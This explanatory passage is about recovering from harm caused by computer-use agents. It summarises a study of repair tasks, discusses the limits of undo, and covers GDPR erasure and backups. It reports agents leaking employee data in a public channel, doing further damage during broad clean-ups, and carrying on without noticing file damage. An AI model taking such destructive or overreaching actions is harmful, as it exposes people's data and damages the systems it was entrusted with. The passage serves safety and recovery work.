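The agent that caused the harm could in principle repair it. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 50 tasks that begin after the damage is done. In one, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of employees' details in a public channel. A good repair deletes the post, checks who still has access, sends the file to the right channel and tells the people affected, but it can't undo the disclosure to colleagues who have already opened the file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did rather poorly unaided. Another version used a second model, trained on human judgments,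 to choose among ten plans, and people preferred its repairs about 67% of the time.

People also disagreed widely about which repair plan was better, though on average they preferred quick, narrow repairs to thorough ones. Such repairs suit agents because a broad clean-up gives an agent more chances to do further damage, as happened at DataTalks.Club. However, the tests cover only harm that somebody has already detected, and in most public reports of file damage the agent carried on without detecting it.

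### Where undo stops working

A time-limited undo works only if somebody notices the mistake before the window closes. For deletions, the share of harm undone (u in the formula for damage) is roughly the share of mistakes noticed in time multiplied by the share of restores that work. If a company notices 80% of its mistaken deletions in time and 90% of its restores succeed, u is 72%, and more than a quarter of the harm remains. Sending a daily list of pending deletions to someone who knows what the data is for could raise the share noticed in time with very little effort.

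Undo also works only in the system that made the change. Suppose an agent sets the price of a product at €4 instead of €40, and 300 customers order it within the hour. Restoring the price takes a second, but the orders, payments and delivery labels are in other systems, and the company has to honour or cancel each sale. These consequences build up the longer a mistake stands, so an action that was fully reversible at first may, within an hour, be one the company can only compensate for.

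The law sometimes requires data to be deleted permanently. The GDPR gives people in the EU a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased without undue delay, and a company normally has one month to tell them what it has done. A 48-hour holding period fits within that month, but a monthly backup kept for 89 days is harder to reconcile with it. Restoring an old backup can also bring back data the company had already erased, so the company needs a separate record of erasures to repeat after each restore.

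One way to delete a person's data on request is to encrypt it with a key used only for that person and then destroy the key, which makes every copy unreadable, including those in backups. If an agent destroys the wrong keys, however, backups of the data can't restore it, so keys also need a short holding period before they are destroyed.
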